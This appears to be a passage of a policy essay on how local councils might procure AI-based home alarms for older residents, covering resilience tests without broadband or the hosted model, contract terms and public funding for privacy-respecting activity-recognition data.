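Before signing a contract, a council could test whether alerts still work without broadband or the hosted model. Its staff would disconnect the broadband in a demonstration flat, open the front door and check whether anybody's phone rang. They would then restore the broadband, block the hosted model and repeat the test. The contract could also set deletion periods, require the resident's consent where possible and require notice of any new model provider. Neither the test nor these terms prescribe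 where the model runs, so systems based on any of the four views could compete on results. A council could also ask for a model on servers controlled by a care organisation, the arrangement that Civitarese and colleagues prefer.

Strict conditions could raise prices, and a council with a fixed budget would then monitor fewer people. An alarm that works 98.8% of the time is better than no alarm. Councils should therefore require only the cheap protections, such as a mobile backup and a warning when the hub goes offline, and give bidders extra credit for the expensive ones. Ruth's daughter buys privately, so she would benefit only if suppliers sold families the same product.

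### Public money for local models

Google and Alibaba already give away models that control household devices well, so a government that paid for another would probably waste its money. Activity recognition, however, is short of good data. Researchers keep reusing data from the same few homes, some of it comes from scripted routines, and the events that matter most are rare. Public funding could pay for recordings from several hundred varied homes, an independent test of how well systems recognize dangerous situations, and security maintenance for open software.

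A programme to collect test data from homes would help supporters of local and mixed systems. It would help Dhekane and Ploetz at least as much, because classifiers and methods that compare embeddings need the same data. But the programme is meant to protect older people's privacy, and it would begin by recording them at home, including some who couldn't give informed consent. Volunteers could act out many of the night-time departures, and researchers could send models to the homes for testing instead of collecting the recordings.
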